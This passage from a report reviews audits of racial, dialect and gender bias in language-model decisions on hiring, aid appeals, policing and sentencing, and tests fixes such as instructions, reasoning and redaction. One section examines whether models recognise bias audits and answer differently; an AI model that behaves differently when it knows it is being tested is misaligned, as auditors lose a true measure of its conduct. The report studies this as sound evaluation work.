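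Some of their pairs are faulty. One sentence about being exhausted becomes "tired as hell" in the other version, which adds a mild swear word. One of the supposedly Standard sentences contains "ain't". Several other pairs differ only in details such as a dropped "g", which would make a dialect effect harder to detect.

A model could penalize a dialect because it associates the writer with a race or because it rates any low-prestige variety lower. Comparing only Standard and African American English can't separate these explanations. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji tried to separate them by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). They wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties, then measured how strongly ten open-weight models linked each writer with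 words such as "reliable" and "shady" when judging the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate.

Abdullah and Orji found that models associate different language varieties with different stereotypes, but this finding alone doesn't show whether race or prestige is responsible. A penalty for Pidgin but not for Nigerian Standard English would point to prestige, while a penalty for both could also reflect race or nationality. Race can't explain every dialect penalty, because *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found negative associations and biased decisions about speakers of dialects such as Bavarian.

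Tests of a model's output can detect dialect bias as long as the auditor varies the dialect. Törnberg recorded only yes-or-no answers and still found large gaps. Abdullah was therefore too pessimistic in telling Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that ordinary output tests won't catch this bias because it lies in the probabilities of words.

Models that take speech as input can also respond to accent, which a written transcript leaves out. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a study in which Google and OpenAI models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script.

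### Is it bias to call a dialect unprofessional?

One objection is that "professional tone" describes a social convention. American offices expect Standard English in formal writing, so a model that calls "he ain't done nothin" unprofessional may be accurately reflecting what most employers would think. Törnberg replies that African American English follows its own rules and that the penalty has no linguistic basis, but this doesn't really answer the objection, because the label concerns social expectations rather than grammar.

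The objection is therefore reasonable for tone. It also applies to much of the "educated speaker" gap, since that phrase partly describes a way of speaking. When Törnberg asked whether the person had attended university, the gap was only 6.1 points, compared with 68.8 for "educated speaker". The university gap may be small partly because the introductions gave models little reason to answer "yes" in either dialect. Kondapally and colleagues similarly found larger gaps for articulation than for determination.

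But conventions vary, and a model may apply the wrong one. Agbeleoba found in *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting* that GPT-4 rated news texts as less professional when they were in Nigerian English, although Nigeria's government and national news media use that variety. Those ratings were wrong by local standards, though the study had only four pairs of texts.

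Even an accurate tone label can do harm if an agency uses it for decisions that shouldn't depend on tone. For example, how professional a tenant's complaint about heating sounds shouldn't affect how soon an inspector visits, because it doesn't show whether the apartment is cold.

Hireability is harder to judge because formal writing matters for a press officer but hardly at all for a roofer, and Törnberg's label didn't specify a job. A 30-point penalty for every job would be hard to defend.

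The objection fails for judgments of intelligence, because people learn a dialect from their family and neighbours, and following its grammar doesn't indicate low ability. It also fails for credibility, which can decide an asylum claim or a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. Some readers may well find statements in African American English less believable. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a Black speaker's alibi less trustworthy, and the speaker more criminal, when he used the dialect. A model that reproduces this reaction is repeating a prejudice about a factual question rather than applying a rule of etiquette.

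The objection is weakest for guilt, because no convention makes a dialect evidence of a crime. Even if dialect could help to predict a prison record because Black Americans are more likely to have been in prison, a model that relied on it would be using dialect as a proxy for race. A group's imprisonment rate is not evidence of what one defendant did. It is unclear how often current models make this mistake. Hofmann's conviction results come from models released by mid-2023, Llama 4 Maverick's answers about prison are extreme, and Ullasci and colleagues found almost no difference in predictions of trouble.

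An auditor can separate the effect of dialect from that of informality by adding a third version of each complaint, written in Standard English with casual wording and typing errors. Hofmann and colleagues ran similar checks with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general dislike of dialects or errors could not adequately explain their results. In an audit of an agency's own files, people who speak African American English should write or check the African American English version, because an outsider working from a list of dialect features can produce sentences that nobody would say.

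## Why do audits of similar models reach opposite results?

Researchers have tested hiring more than any other decision, and their results conflict. Some studies find that language models penalise Black applicants, some that models favour them, and some that race makes no clear difference. The studies differ in the models they test and in the names, applications and questions they use. Most of the gaps are also small, so a modest change in a study's design can reverse them.

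### Penalised, favoured or neither

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They randomised each résumé's work history, education and skills, and added a name that signalled race and gender. Compared with white men, Black men scored 0.30 points lower, Black women 0.38 points higher and white women 0.22 points higher. About 35% of the résumés scored at least 80. If employers hired everyone who reached that score, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to get a job than similar white men. An and colleagues later tested four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that many of the five penalised Black men.

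Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They took real applications from 801 people seeking teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rated the versions from 1 to 5. They generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. When asked for an applicant's race, the models usually gave the intended one, in most cases more than 90% of the time, so they had probably also detected it when rating the applications.

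*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, found little difference in how models treated ethnic groups. Twenty models chose between two people in 24 scenarios, including whom to grant asylum, arrest or deport. Rozado stated each person's ethnicity, added a matching name, and repeated every choice with the identities swapped. Most models showed no significant ethnic difference when being chosen was good for the person, and no model showed one when it was bad. However, the ethnicity results combine all the good outcomes into one group and all the bad outcomes into another, so they could hide a gap in asylum or arrest decisions.

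An audit's result can depend heavily on the choice of names. In An and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.16 points higher than white women, but Black men 0.30 points lower than white men. Averaged over both genders, Black applicants scored only 0.07 points lower. An auditor who used only women's names would have concluded that the model favours Black applicants, and one who used only men's names would have concluded that it favours white applicants.

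### Did the direction reverse in newer models?

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran the same audit on 14 models. It created four matched pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job postings, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. Each model answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points against Black applicants. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would no longer be significant after a correction for multiple tests.

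Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them closer to it. OpenAI's models fit this account, since the gap went from 2.12 points against Black applicants in GPT-3.5 to 0.61 in their favour in GPT-4o-mini, and then to almost nothing in GPT-5.4-mini. Anthropic's models do not, because Claude 3 Haiku had no significant gap and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black applicants by 0.70 points. The gap in Meta's models varied widely within a few months, from 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants in Llama 3.1 8B to an insignificant 0.16 in their favour in the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

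Gaebler and colleagues also suspect that developers' efforts to correct bias caused the advantage they found, but neither team compared the same model before and after such training.

The age of a model also can't explain why audits of GPT-3.5 disagree. Gao and colleagues found a clear penalty for Black applicants, An and colleagues found one only for Black men, and Gaebler and colleagues found an advantage for Black applicants. Part of this disagreement may still come from the model, because OpenAI released several versions under that name and Gaebler and colleagues used a later one than Gao and colleagues.

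### One at a time or side by side

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) proposes that question format explains much of the conflict between audits. Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education, modelled on real crowdfunding campaigns, and used names to signal race and gender. Fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among them.

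A positive number in the table means that the models favoured minority claimants over white ones, and an asterisk marks a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero.

| Group | Rated alone (points) | Ranked side by side (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09* | No significant effect |
| Hispanic | +0.06* | −0.044 |
| Asian | +0.05* | −0.067* |

The direction reversed clearly only for Asian claimants. For Black claimants, an advantage disappeared.

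Format also doesn't explain the earlier conflict well. Lukk lists several previous audits that had models rate applicants one at a time, and their results differ in the direction of bias. Gaebler and colleagues found an advantage for minorities, while Salinas and colleagues found a penalty.

### How a disguised audit works

If four applications are identical except for the names, a model could easily work out that the comparison is a test of bias. Lukk calls this presentation transparent. In a disguised audit, the applications in each prompt also differ in content, and the auditor balances the differences over many prompts. Here is an invented example with four applications of different quality:

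| Prompt | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong, white | Good, Hispanic | Fair, Asian | Weak, Black |
| 2 | Good, Black | Strong, Asian | Weak, Hispanic | Fair, white |
| 3 | Fair, Hispanic | Weak, white | Strong, Black | Good, Asian |
| 4 | Weak, Asian | Fair, Black | Good, white | Strong, Hispanic |

Across the prompts, each group appears once at each level of quality and once in each place in the list. A model that ranked only by quality would therefore give every group the same average rank. Any one prompt looks like an ordinary set of applicants.

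In a disguised audit, however, large differences in quality between applications can outweigh a small effect of the name, just as the facts of a stabbing outweighed the caller's description in the police-call audit. The audit would be most likely to detect this effect if the applications differed in content but were close in merit.

When the models Lukk tested divided the money between appeals that differed only in the claimants' race, nearly all gave everyone the same amount. The average gap between white and minority claimants was $36. In disguised prompts it was $121, about 5% of what each of four people would get in an equal split. The reason for the need had a much larger effect. For example, people who had lost their income through an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had led to the problem.

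Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate bias. That may be true, but the two dollar figures exaggerate the difference. They average each model's absolute gap, which chance alone can raise above zero. Chance inflates the figure for disguised prompts more, because equal shares leave no room for random variation. A placebo test with the same mix of appeals but names from only one group would show how much of the $121 is due to chance.

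### A check in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put the same 40 names on each of 12 profiles per domain. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered 40,726 requests in total. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in groups of four, with ties allowed.

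The researchers planned 36 comparisons across three domains, three formats and four pairs of groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each against white applicants, and women against men). None was significant after they corrected for multiple tests. Their main test was whether the result for Black job applicants changed between rating and ranking. It changed by 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17, which is too wide to rule out a reversal of the size Lukk reported.

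In the hiring ratings, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants (interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half of Lukk's 0.090. The advantage was almost the same in lending, at 0.045 points (interval 0.016 to 0.074), and close to zero in triage. The lending interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.0025, but the correction requires the smallest of the 36 p-values to be below 0.0014. A small advantage for Black applicants in hiring and lending seems more likely than none, even though it was not significant after the correction.

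Vohra and Ravikiran also used equivalence tests to find out which effects they could exclude:

| Possible effect for Black applicants | Excluded? |
|---|---|
| A rating advantage of 0.090 points, in any of the three domains | Yes |
| A penalty of 0.067 positions in hiring rankings | Yes, after they added 12,000 ranked applications |
| The same penalty in lending rankings | No, since they could reliably detect only 0.132 positions or more |
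| The same penalty in triage rankings | No, since they could reliably detect only 0.232 positions or more |

They disclose that they added the 12,000 applications after seeing the first hiring result. The equivalence test for hiring rankings uses the 0.067 positions from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, but it compares Black and white applicants, and Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The test therefore doesn't rule out a penalty of that size for Asian job applicants.

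The gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2, but this result is less reassuring than it looks. If the name had changed even 1% of the answers, the interval would have been about three times as wide, so the models must have given nearly the same answer to each profile whatever the name. Most of the 12 profiles were probably clear cases, where a different name was unlikely to change the decision. In Gao and colleagues' audit, swapping the names changed 2% to 15% of decisions, depending on the model.

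The study used only names as cues, so it gives no evidence about dialect, stated race or dress. It also gives no evidence about religion. Because the models could rank applicants as equal, it does not show how they would rank them if the prompt did not allow ties.

Vohra and Ravikiran then ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Black claimants gained 0.193 points in ratings and Asian claimants lost 0.064 positions in rankings, the same directions Lukk found. Both intervals include zero, so the results only weakly suggest that something in the aid appeals produces the effects.

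### The order of the applicants

In the disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained an average of 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran's title accurately says that effects such as that of listing order "rival" demographic bias, but they could not establish that the effect of order is larger.

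Other studies found stronger order effects. In Rozado's gender experiments, models chose the first person 57.2% of the time when being chosen was desirable. *Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026) found that models tend to prefer the first option when the options are good and a later one when they are poor. When GPT-4o-mini chose between a man's and a woman's résumé, it picked the one in the favoured position 92.8% of the time. The researchers had selected résumés of similar quality whose order affected the choice, so this figure would be lower for ordinary applicants.

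Showing every pair in both orders stops the order from favouring one group, but it can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model values one applicant at 5.0 and the other at 5.1, and being first adds 0.2. At temperature zero, it chooses whoever comes first:

weaker applicant first: 5.0 + 0.2 = 5.2, against 5.1

stronger applicant first: 5.1 + 0.2 = 5.3, against 5.0

Each applicant wins once, so the auditor would report no gap even if the extra 0.1 came from a white-sounding name. Yin and colleagues recommend repeating such comparisons at a higher temperature, where the preferred applicant wins more than half the time. An agency would need this check if it has a model rank claims in a single prompt, but not if it submits each claim separately.

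### Do models recognise the test?

In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. Only some of the questions listed possible purposes. The table shows how often the models called a request a fairness or bias test, and how often they had ranked all four applicants as equal.

| What differed between the four applications | Test, chosen from a list | Test, in the model's own words | All ranked equal |
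|---|---|---|---|
| Racial group of the name | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood, with names from one group | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Quality and racial group | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Quality, with names from one group | 74% | 5% | 0% |

The models called the hobby comparison a fairness test exactly as often as the racial one, so they seem to have been responding to nearly identical applications rather than to race. The list also made this answer more common. When the applications differed in quality and all the names came from one group, the models called the comparison a fairness test 74% of the time with the list and 5% without it.

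These results weaken one of Lukk's arguments. Lukk suggests that models may share money equally because they recognise a bias test, and points out that they rarely shared it equally when the appeals differed in the cause of the need. But the cause can be a reason to give someone more. Hobbies are a better control because they give no such reason, and the models treated applicants with different hobbies equally too. The models may have given these applicants the same answer because their applications were otherwise identical.

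Vohra and Ravikiran can't rule out that recognising a fairness test changed the models' answers, because the prompts that models recognised were also the ones with identical applications. Asking a model about a prompt afterwards also doesn't show what influenced its original answer. The problem is probably smaller in audits that send each version of a file separately, because none of the models described a prompt with a single application as a fairness test in its own words.

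### Passing a direct test and failing an indirect one

Question benchmarks such as BBQ test for bias more directly. A question in this style might mention a Black man and a white man outside a shop and ask which was stealing. If the text doesn't say, the correct answer is that there is not enough information. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of such ambiguous questions.

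They then gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a list of words and told them to write one of two group labels after each. For "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant words, the score is:

bias = share of the words labelled "black" that are unpleasant + share of the words labelled "white" that are pleasant − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a complete match with the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "black" after all eight unpleasant words and "white" after all eight pleasant ones, which gives a score of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Across all the models, Bai and colleagues found significant associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

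In one decision task, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 recommended the white candidate for the executive post more often. The decisions were less biased than the word associations, but still significantly biased.

These results differ from BBQ's partly because of the format. BBQ lets the model answer that it can't tell, while these tasks required it to assign a group to every word or job. "Black" and "white" are also colours with their own associations, such as darkness, and the bias was weaker when the researchers used African names instead. In the hiring task, the model wrote the profiles itself and may have given the two candidates different qualifications, so they were not a matched pair.

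Later work has repeated the main finding. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the word test to medical topics and newer models, including GPT-4o, and found an average score of 0.38 overall and 0.61 for race. *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not* (2025) rewrote BBQ so that the text implied people's identities instead of stating them, and GPT-4o's performance fell substantially. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to follow human values can strengthen biased word associations. However, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason before answering reduces some of these biases.

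None of these tests shows how a model would decide a real case. A high BBQ score, for example, is poor evidence that a model will treat two benefit claimants equally, because a caseworker's prompt may only imply their race and may not offer "not enough information" as an answer.

### Which explanations have the best evidence?

**Differences between models** are the best-supported explanation for the opposite results. Gao and colleagues kept the prompt, names and applications the same, and the gap ranged across models from 2.12 points against Black applicants to 3.01 in their favour. The claim that newer models have the opposite bias to older ones is less certain because it relies on one model from 2023.

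Audits also differ in the **identity cue** they use. Tonneau and colleagues changed only the cue and often got opposite results from the same model. This explains less of the conflict over hiring, because most hiring audits used names, but their lists of names differ too. Yin and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although both names suggest a white man. Results also depend on the comparison group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names, and found that one Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with none. An auditor who compared only the Black names with the nameless résumé would have mistaken the lower score for racial bias.

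There is good but less direct evidence that **the base texts and their context** affect audit results. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added company details and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates, and found gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) changed only the description in the job advertisement. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered six small models' scores for candidates whom the prompt labelled as non-white. Differences in the texts may also explain why Vohra and Ravikiran found no gap in yes-or-no decisions while Gao and colleagues did, because a name is less likely to change the decision in a clear case.

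**The format of the question** has weaker support as an explanation for opposite racial results. Lukk's reversal was small, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not find it with other applications. How an auditor analyzes the answers can matter as much. When Gaebler and colleagues compared the real applicants' ratings without swapping names, Black and Hispanic applicants more often received a 5, but white applicants more often received at least a 4. These differences were imprecise. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a much larger study of 4 million real applications screened by one company's AI tool. The researchers found no adverse impact when they combined all the jobs. When they examined each job separately, 26% of Black applicants had applied for a job where the tool recommended Black applicants at less than 80% of the rate of the group it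 recommended most often. This group disparity may partly reflect differences between the applicants.

The explanation with the least support is that models recognise the test and answer differently because of it. Models can identify an obvious audit when asked, but no study reviewed here separates the effect of recognising the audit from the effect of seeing the same application four times.

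## Can a changed prompt or a hidden name remove the disparity?

An agency that finds a disparity often can't retrain the model, but it can change the model's input by telling the model not to discriminate, adding facts to the case, asking for reasoning before the answer, or hiding the identity cue. Instructions, added facts and reasoning have each reduced a gap in some experiments and left it unchanged or widened it in others. Hiding a name reliably removes that name's effect, but it may barely change the difference in outcomes between real groups.

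### Telling the model not to discriminate

An instruction to ignore race could work because developers train models to follow instructions. But the identity cue stays in the prompt, so the model has to offset an influence of unknown size, and it may correct too little or too much.

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. The researchers worked at Anthropic and tested the company's Claude 2. They had a language model suggest decisions that people might delegate to AI, and kept 70 of them, including granting parole, public housing and work visas. Each prompt described a person and asked a yes-or-no question, with "yes" always the better outcome for that person. Combining the 70 decisions with nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 9,450 prompts. A second set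 used names instead of stating race and gender.

They analysed the answers with a mixed-effects regression:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

Here y is the log-odds of "yes", log[P(yes) / P(no)]. X contains the person's age, gender and race, and β contains their average effects. Zu gives each of the 70 questions its own baseline and demographic effects, and ε is the remaining error. Tamkin and colleagues call each value in β a discrimination score, measured relative to a 60-year-old white man. If he had a 50% chance of a "yes", someone with a score of +1 would have a 73% chance.

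Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups, and disadvantaged older people. The racial effects were much smaller when names were used instead of explicit racial labels, and the effect for Black names was not statistically significant.

The researchers then added instructions to the prompts. In one version, they told the model that it was illegal to consider protected characteristics. In another, they told it that the profile included these characteristics only because of a technical quirk, and that it should decide as if it had seen a redacted version. Each instruction reduced the average score across seven characteristics to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%.

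The decisions with and without these instructions correlated at about 0.92, which Tamkin and colleagues treat as a sign that the instructions did little harm to the decisions. But correlation can't detect a shift that affects every score equally. If an instruction added two points to every log-odds score, the correlation would be 1, even though many refusals would become approvals.

A later study, *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026), found large shifts of this kind. Christian and Mazor adapted 65 of these scenarios so that the versions differed only in race, gender and the grammar that depends on them. They also wrote a blinded version of each scenario, which left out race and gender and used "they" as the pronoun. The table shows the average absolute difference in log-odds between the models'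 answers to the unblinded and blinded versions.

| Added to the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as you would if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy, with an instruction to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The three instructions without a redacted copy partly reduced the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people after each one. With a redacted copy, no significant group differences remained. However, all four changes moved the answers further from the blinded ones and often made "yes" more likely for everyone. A parole board that added such an instruction might narrow a racial gap but also unintentionally release more people.

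These distances don't show how many decisions changed, because when a model is almost certain, its log-odds can shift by several points without changing its answer. The blinded prompts also seem to have lacked the added instructions, so some of the distance may come from the extra text itself.

In some scenarios the bias reversed. When deciding on a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67, but it favoured women by 1.95 when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender.

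Other attempts have had little success. Gaebler and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to follow federal guidelines against employment discrimination, but its ratings still favoured women and minority applicants. Guey and colleagues told models in their dispatch prompt to judge calls "based solely on" the incident, but a Muslim name or appearance still raised the priority of the abandoned bag. They didn't test the prompt without that line, so it may have prevented larger shifts. General instructions to be fair can also worsen performance on tasks where group membership matters, as Wang and colleagues found when they used debiasing prompts on most of their factual questions.

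### Adding facts and numbers

In the police calls, identity cues had little effect when the violence was clear. Adding relevant facts to a case should similarly reduce the effect of a name. Salinas and colleagues tested this with 14 questions at three levels of detail, or 42 prompt templates. They ran each template 100 times with each of 40 names, for 168,000 answers per model.

The questions covered salaries, elections, chess matches, athletes' rankings and how much to offer a named seller for a bicycle, car or house. Black names were generally at a disadvantage, and the names of Black women had the worst results overall. The main exception was basketball.

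The table shows GPT-4's average opening offers. Each level of detail includes the one above it.

| Item and details | Black names | White names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, no details | $74 | $154 | $80 |
| Bicycle, with make, model and year | $338 | $342 | $4 |
| Bicycle, with a $500 valuation | $394 | $394 | $0 |
| Car, no details | $16,410 | $18,718 | $2,308 |
| Car, with make, model and year | $8,175 | $8,199 | $24 |
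| Car, with a $15,000 valuation | $12,315 | $12,461 | $146 |
| House, no details | $351,640 | $348,488 | −$3,152 |
| House, with size, age and location | $275,710 | $302,528 | $26,818 |
| House, with a $500,000 valuation | $449,412 | $449,675 | $263 |

When the prompt gave no details, GPT-4 offered sellers with Black names less than half as much for a bicycle as it offered sellers with white names. Describing the bicycle removed most of the gap, and giving its value removed the rest. For a house, adding a description created a gap of nearly $27,000. In some answers to the prompt with the description, GPT-4 explicitly assumed that the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot.

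A valuation almost determines the answer. Young and Matthews saw an extreme case in a pilot of their pain audit, where the case notes included the patient's self-reported pain score. Two of the four models copied the score in every response, and the other two copied it in 83% and 61%. The researchers removed the score from the main experiment because a copied score can't reveal a disparity.

A number helps less when the model still has to interpret it. GPT-4 gave city council candidates with Black and white names the same 43% chance of winning, whether or not the prompt described the candidate's background. When the prompt added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the estimates became 45% for Black names and 52% for white names. GPT-4o gave both groups 62% for the same prompt, so the problem doesn't affect every model. Numbers removed the gap in most of the scenarios that Salinas and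 colleagues tested, but an agency can't assume that every relevant number will do so.

The number may itself differ between groups. In the hiring prompts, it was the applicant's previous salary, which was the same for everyone applying for the same job, so relying on it reduced the gap between names. If real Black applicants earned less in their last jobs because of discrimination, a model that relied on previous salaries would pass the name-swap audit and still recommend lower pay for them. Adding free text is no safer, since summaries of case notes had mixed effects on gaps between groups in Lee and colleagues' housing study.

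In the invented benefits referral, evidence that settles how long the brother stayed would help, such as a lease showing that he had moved into his own flat by 1 March. But someone has to find that evidence, and the cases with the greatest risk of bias are often those where nobody has it.

### Asking the model to reason first

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. This could reduce bias by making the model work through the relevant facts and rules. It could also increase bias, because the model builds on the text it has already written, so a stereotype in an early step can influence everything after it.

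*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off. In one task, the models predicted whether defendants in the COMPAS records would reoffend, with each defendant described once as White and once as Non-White.

| Model | Flip rate, reasoning off | Flip rate, reasoning on | New flips: only the White version flagged | New flips: only the Non-White version flagged |
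|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9% | 6.9% | 170 | 174 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.3% | 7.0% | 82 | 269 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.3% | 12.5% | 63 | 116 |

Two other tasks, which varied sex, showed the same rise in flip rates. Across all nine combinations of model and task, reasoning removed 620 of the 688 existing flips (90%), but it created 3,508 new ones among the 40,716 pairs that had agreed (8.6%).

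Pan and colleagues treat the extra flips as bias and rule out sampling noise because they ran the models at temperature zero. But a long chain of reasoning can also magnify the effect of any small edit, and they didn't test a harmless one, such as a paraphrase. Qwen3's new flips went against the two versions almost equally often, as they would if the model were just unstable. The results for the other two models are better evidence of racial bias, because their new flips went against the Non-White version much more often. These flips amount to a counterfactual gap of about 3.7 percentage points in each model. R1-Distill's figures cover only 1,430 of the 5,000 defendants, mainly because it usually refused to answer when reasoning was off.

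The direction varies. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on reasoning for two models, the small advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009 rating points. The intervals overlap widely, so the fall may be due to chance.

In Young and Matthews' pain audit, reasoning changed the answers for all patients more than it changed the differences between patients. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. All 70 unusable answers in their larger study came from models that were reasoning, often because the model reached its word limit before answering.

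Reasoning has equally mixed effects on tests of stereotypes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* found that it weakened biased associations in some model families but not all. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that reasoning models were less accurate on ambiguous questions than comparable models without built-in reasoning. Yet switching the reasoning off lowered the average accuracy of two of them by more than 10 percentage points, so an agency can't assume that disabling it will reduce bias. In *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025), wrong answers to questions about age often began by restating the facts neutrally, then drifted towards a stereotype. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), which studied gender bias, concludes that prompting a model to reason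 is unreliable because any improvement fails to carry over to other settings.

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A model can get better at recognising a stereotype in a quiz and still become less consistent in its judgments about defendants. The COMPAS and pain results are more relevant to an agency than the quizzes, and nothing in them suggests that reasoning will reduce a disparity.

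### Hiding names and other cues

Redaction is the only one of these changes that guarantees a counterfactual gap of zero, because a name the model never receives can't affect its answer. The guarantee covers only the cue that is removed. Redaction also doesn't guarantee equal outcomes. The invented model in the first section already ignored names, and it still had a 15-point disparity, which came from arrest records.

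Gaebler and colleagues found something similar with real applications for teaching jobs. They removed names, pronouns, titles, colleges and other obvious signs of race and gender, then had GPT-3.5 rate the applications again. To compare groups, they used the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by another's. The ratios changed relatively little, though they were imprecise to begin with, so the removal could have brought a modest improvement. Most of the difference between groups evidently did not depend on the names.

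The redacted applications still contained a lot of information about race. A simple statistical model trained on half of them could predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately in the other half. An applicant's earlier jobs or way of speaking in the interview might have indicated their race or gender.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested whether language models can infer an applicant's ethnic background from a résumé without a name. They wrote 620 such résumés for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. Most had an extra passage about activities and interests that hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right with the most obvious hints, but their accuracy with the faintest ones ranged from 8.6% to 69%.

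These figures show what models can infer from planted hints, not how often real redacted files contain such hints. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that in anonymised German résumés written by language models, gender was easy to recover but ethnicity was not. A model may also infer someone's background without acting on it. When Chen and Xiao's models scored the résumés for suitability, any common effect of background was below 0.13 points out of 100. Their shortlisting test was less informative because most of the models shortlisted everyone.

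Since January 2025, a 2022 California law, Assembly Bill 2778, has required prosecutors to make a first charging decision from a file redacted to hide race, with exceptions for some types of case. They then review the full file and must document the reason if their decision changes. Redaction could reduce bias in how a prosecutor reads a file, but not bias in whom the police arrest or how they describe a suspect's behaviour.

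Redaction has other limits:

- It can't hide dialect without rewriting what the person said, which can change the meaning, as replacing "be sayin" with "is saying" would.
- It can remove evidence, such as the applicant's religion in a claim of religious persecution. In the benefits referral, a careful redactor would replace "the whole of Ramadan" with "29 or 30 days", because simply deleting the phrase would hide the breach of the 28-day rule.
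- It doesn't make a model more accurate. Mistakes caused by untranslated documents, for example, would remain.

Some agencies can withhold details from the model that officials will need later. A dispatch centre, for example, could remove a suspect's race and religious dress before a model sets the priority, then send the full description to the officers. Christian and Mazor tried a version in which the model could send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of itself. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used this option in only 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%, and their redactions sometimes left in gendered pronouns. An office that already has a reliable redacted copy should give the model only that copy.

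Agencies should still record race and religion separately where the law allows it. Without those records, nobody can check whether outcomes differ between groups after redaction.

### How to check whether a fix works

Suppose the benefits office adds an instruction not to discriminate and repeats its audit of 400 files. Before the change, the name affected 48 recommendations, 30 against Washington and 18 against Becker. Afterwards it affects 30, of which 8 go against Washington and 22 against Becker:

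flip rate: 48/400 = 12% before, 30/400 = 7.5% after

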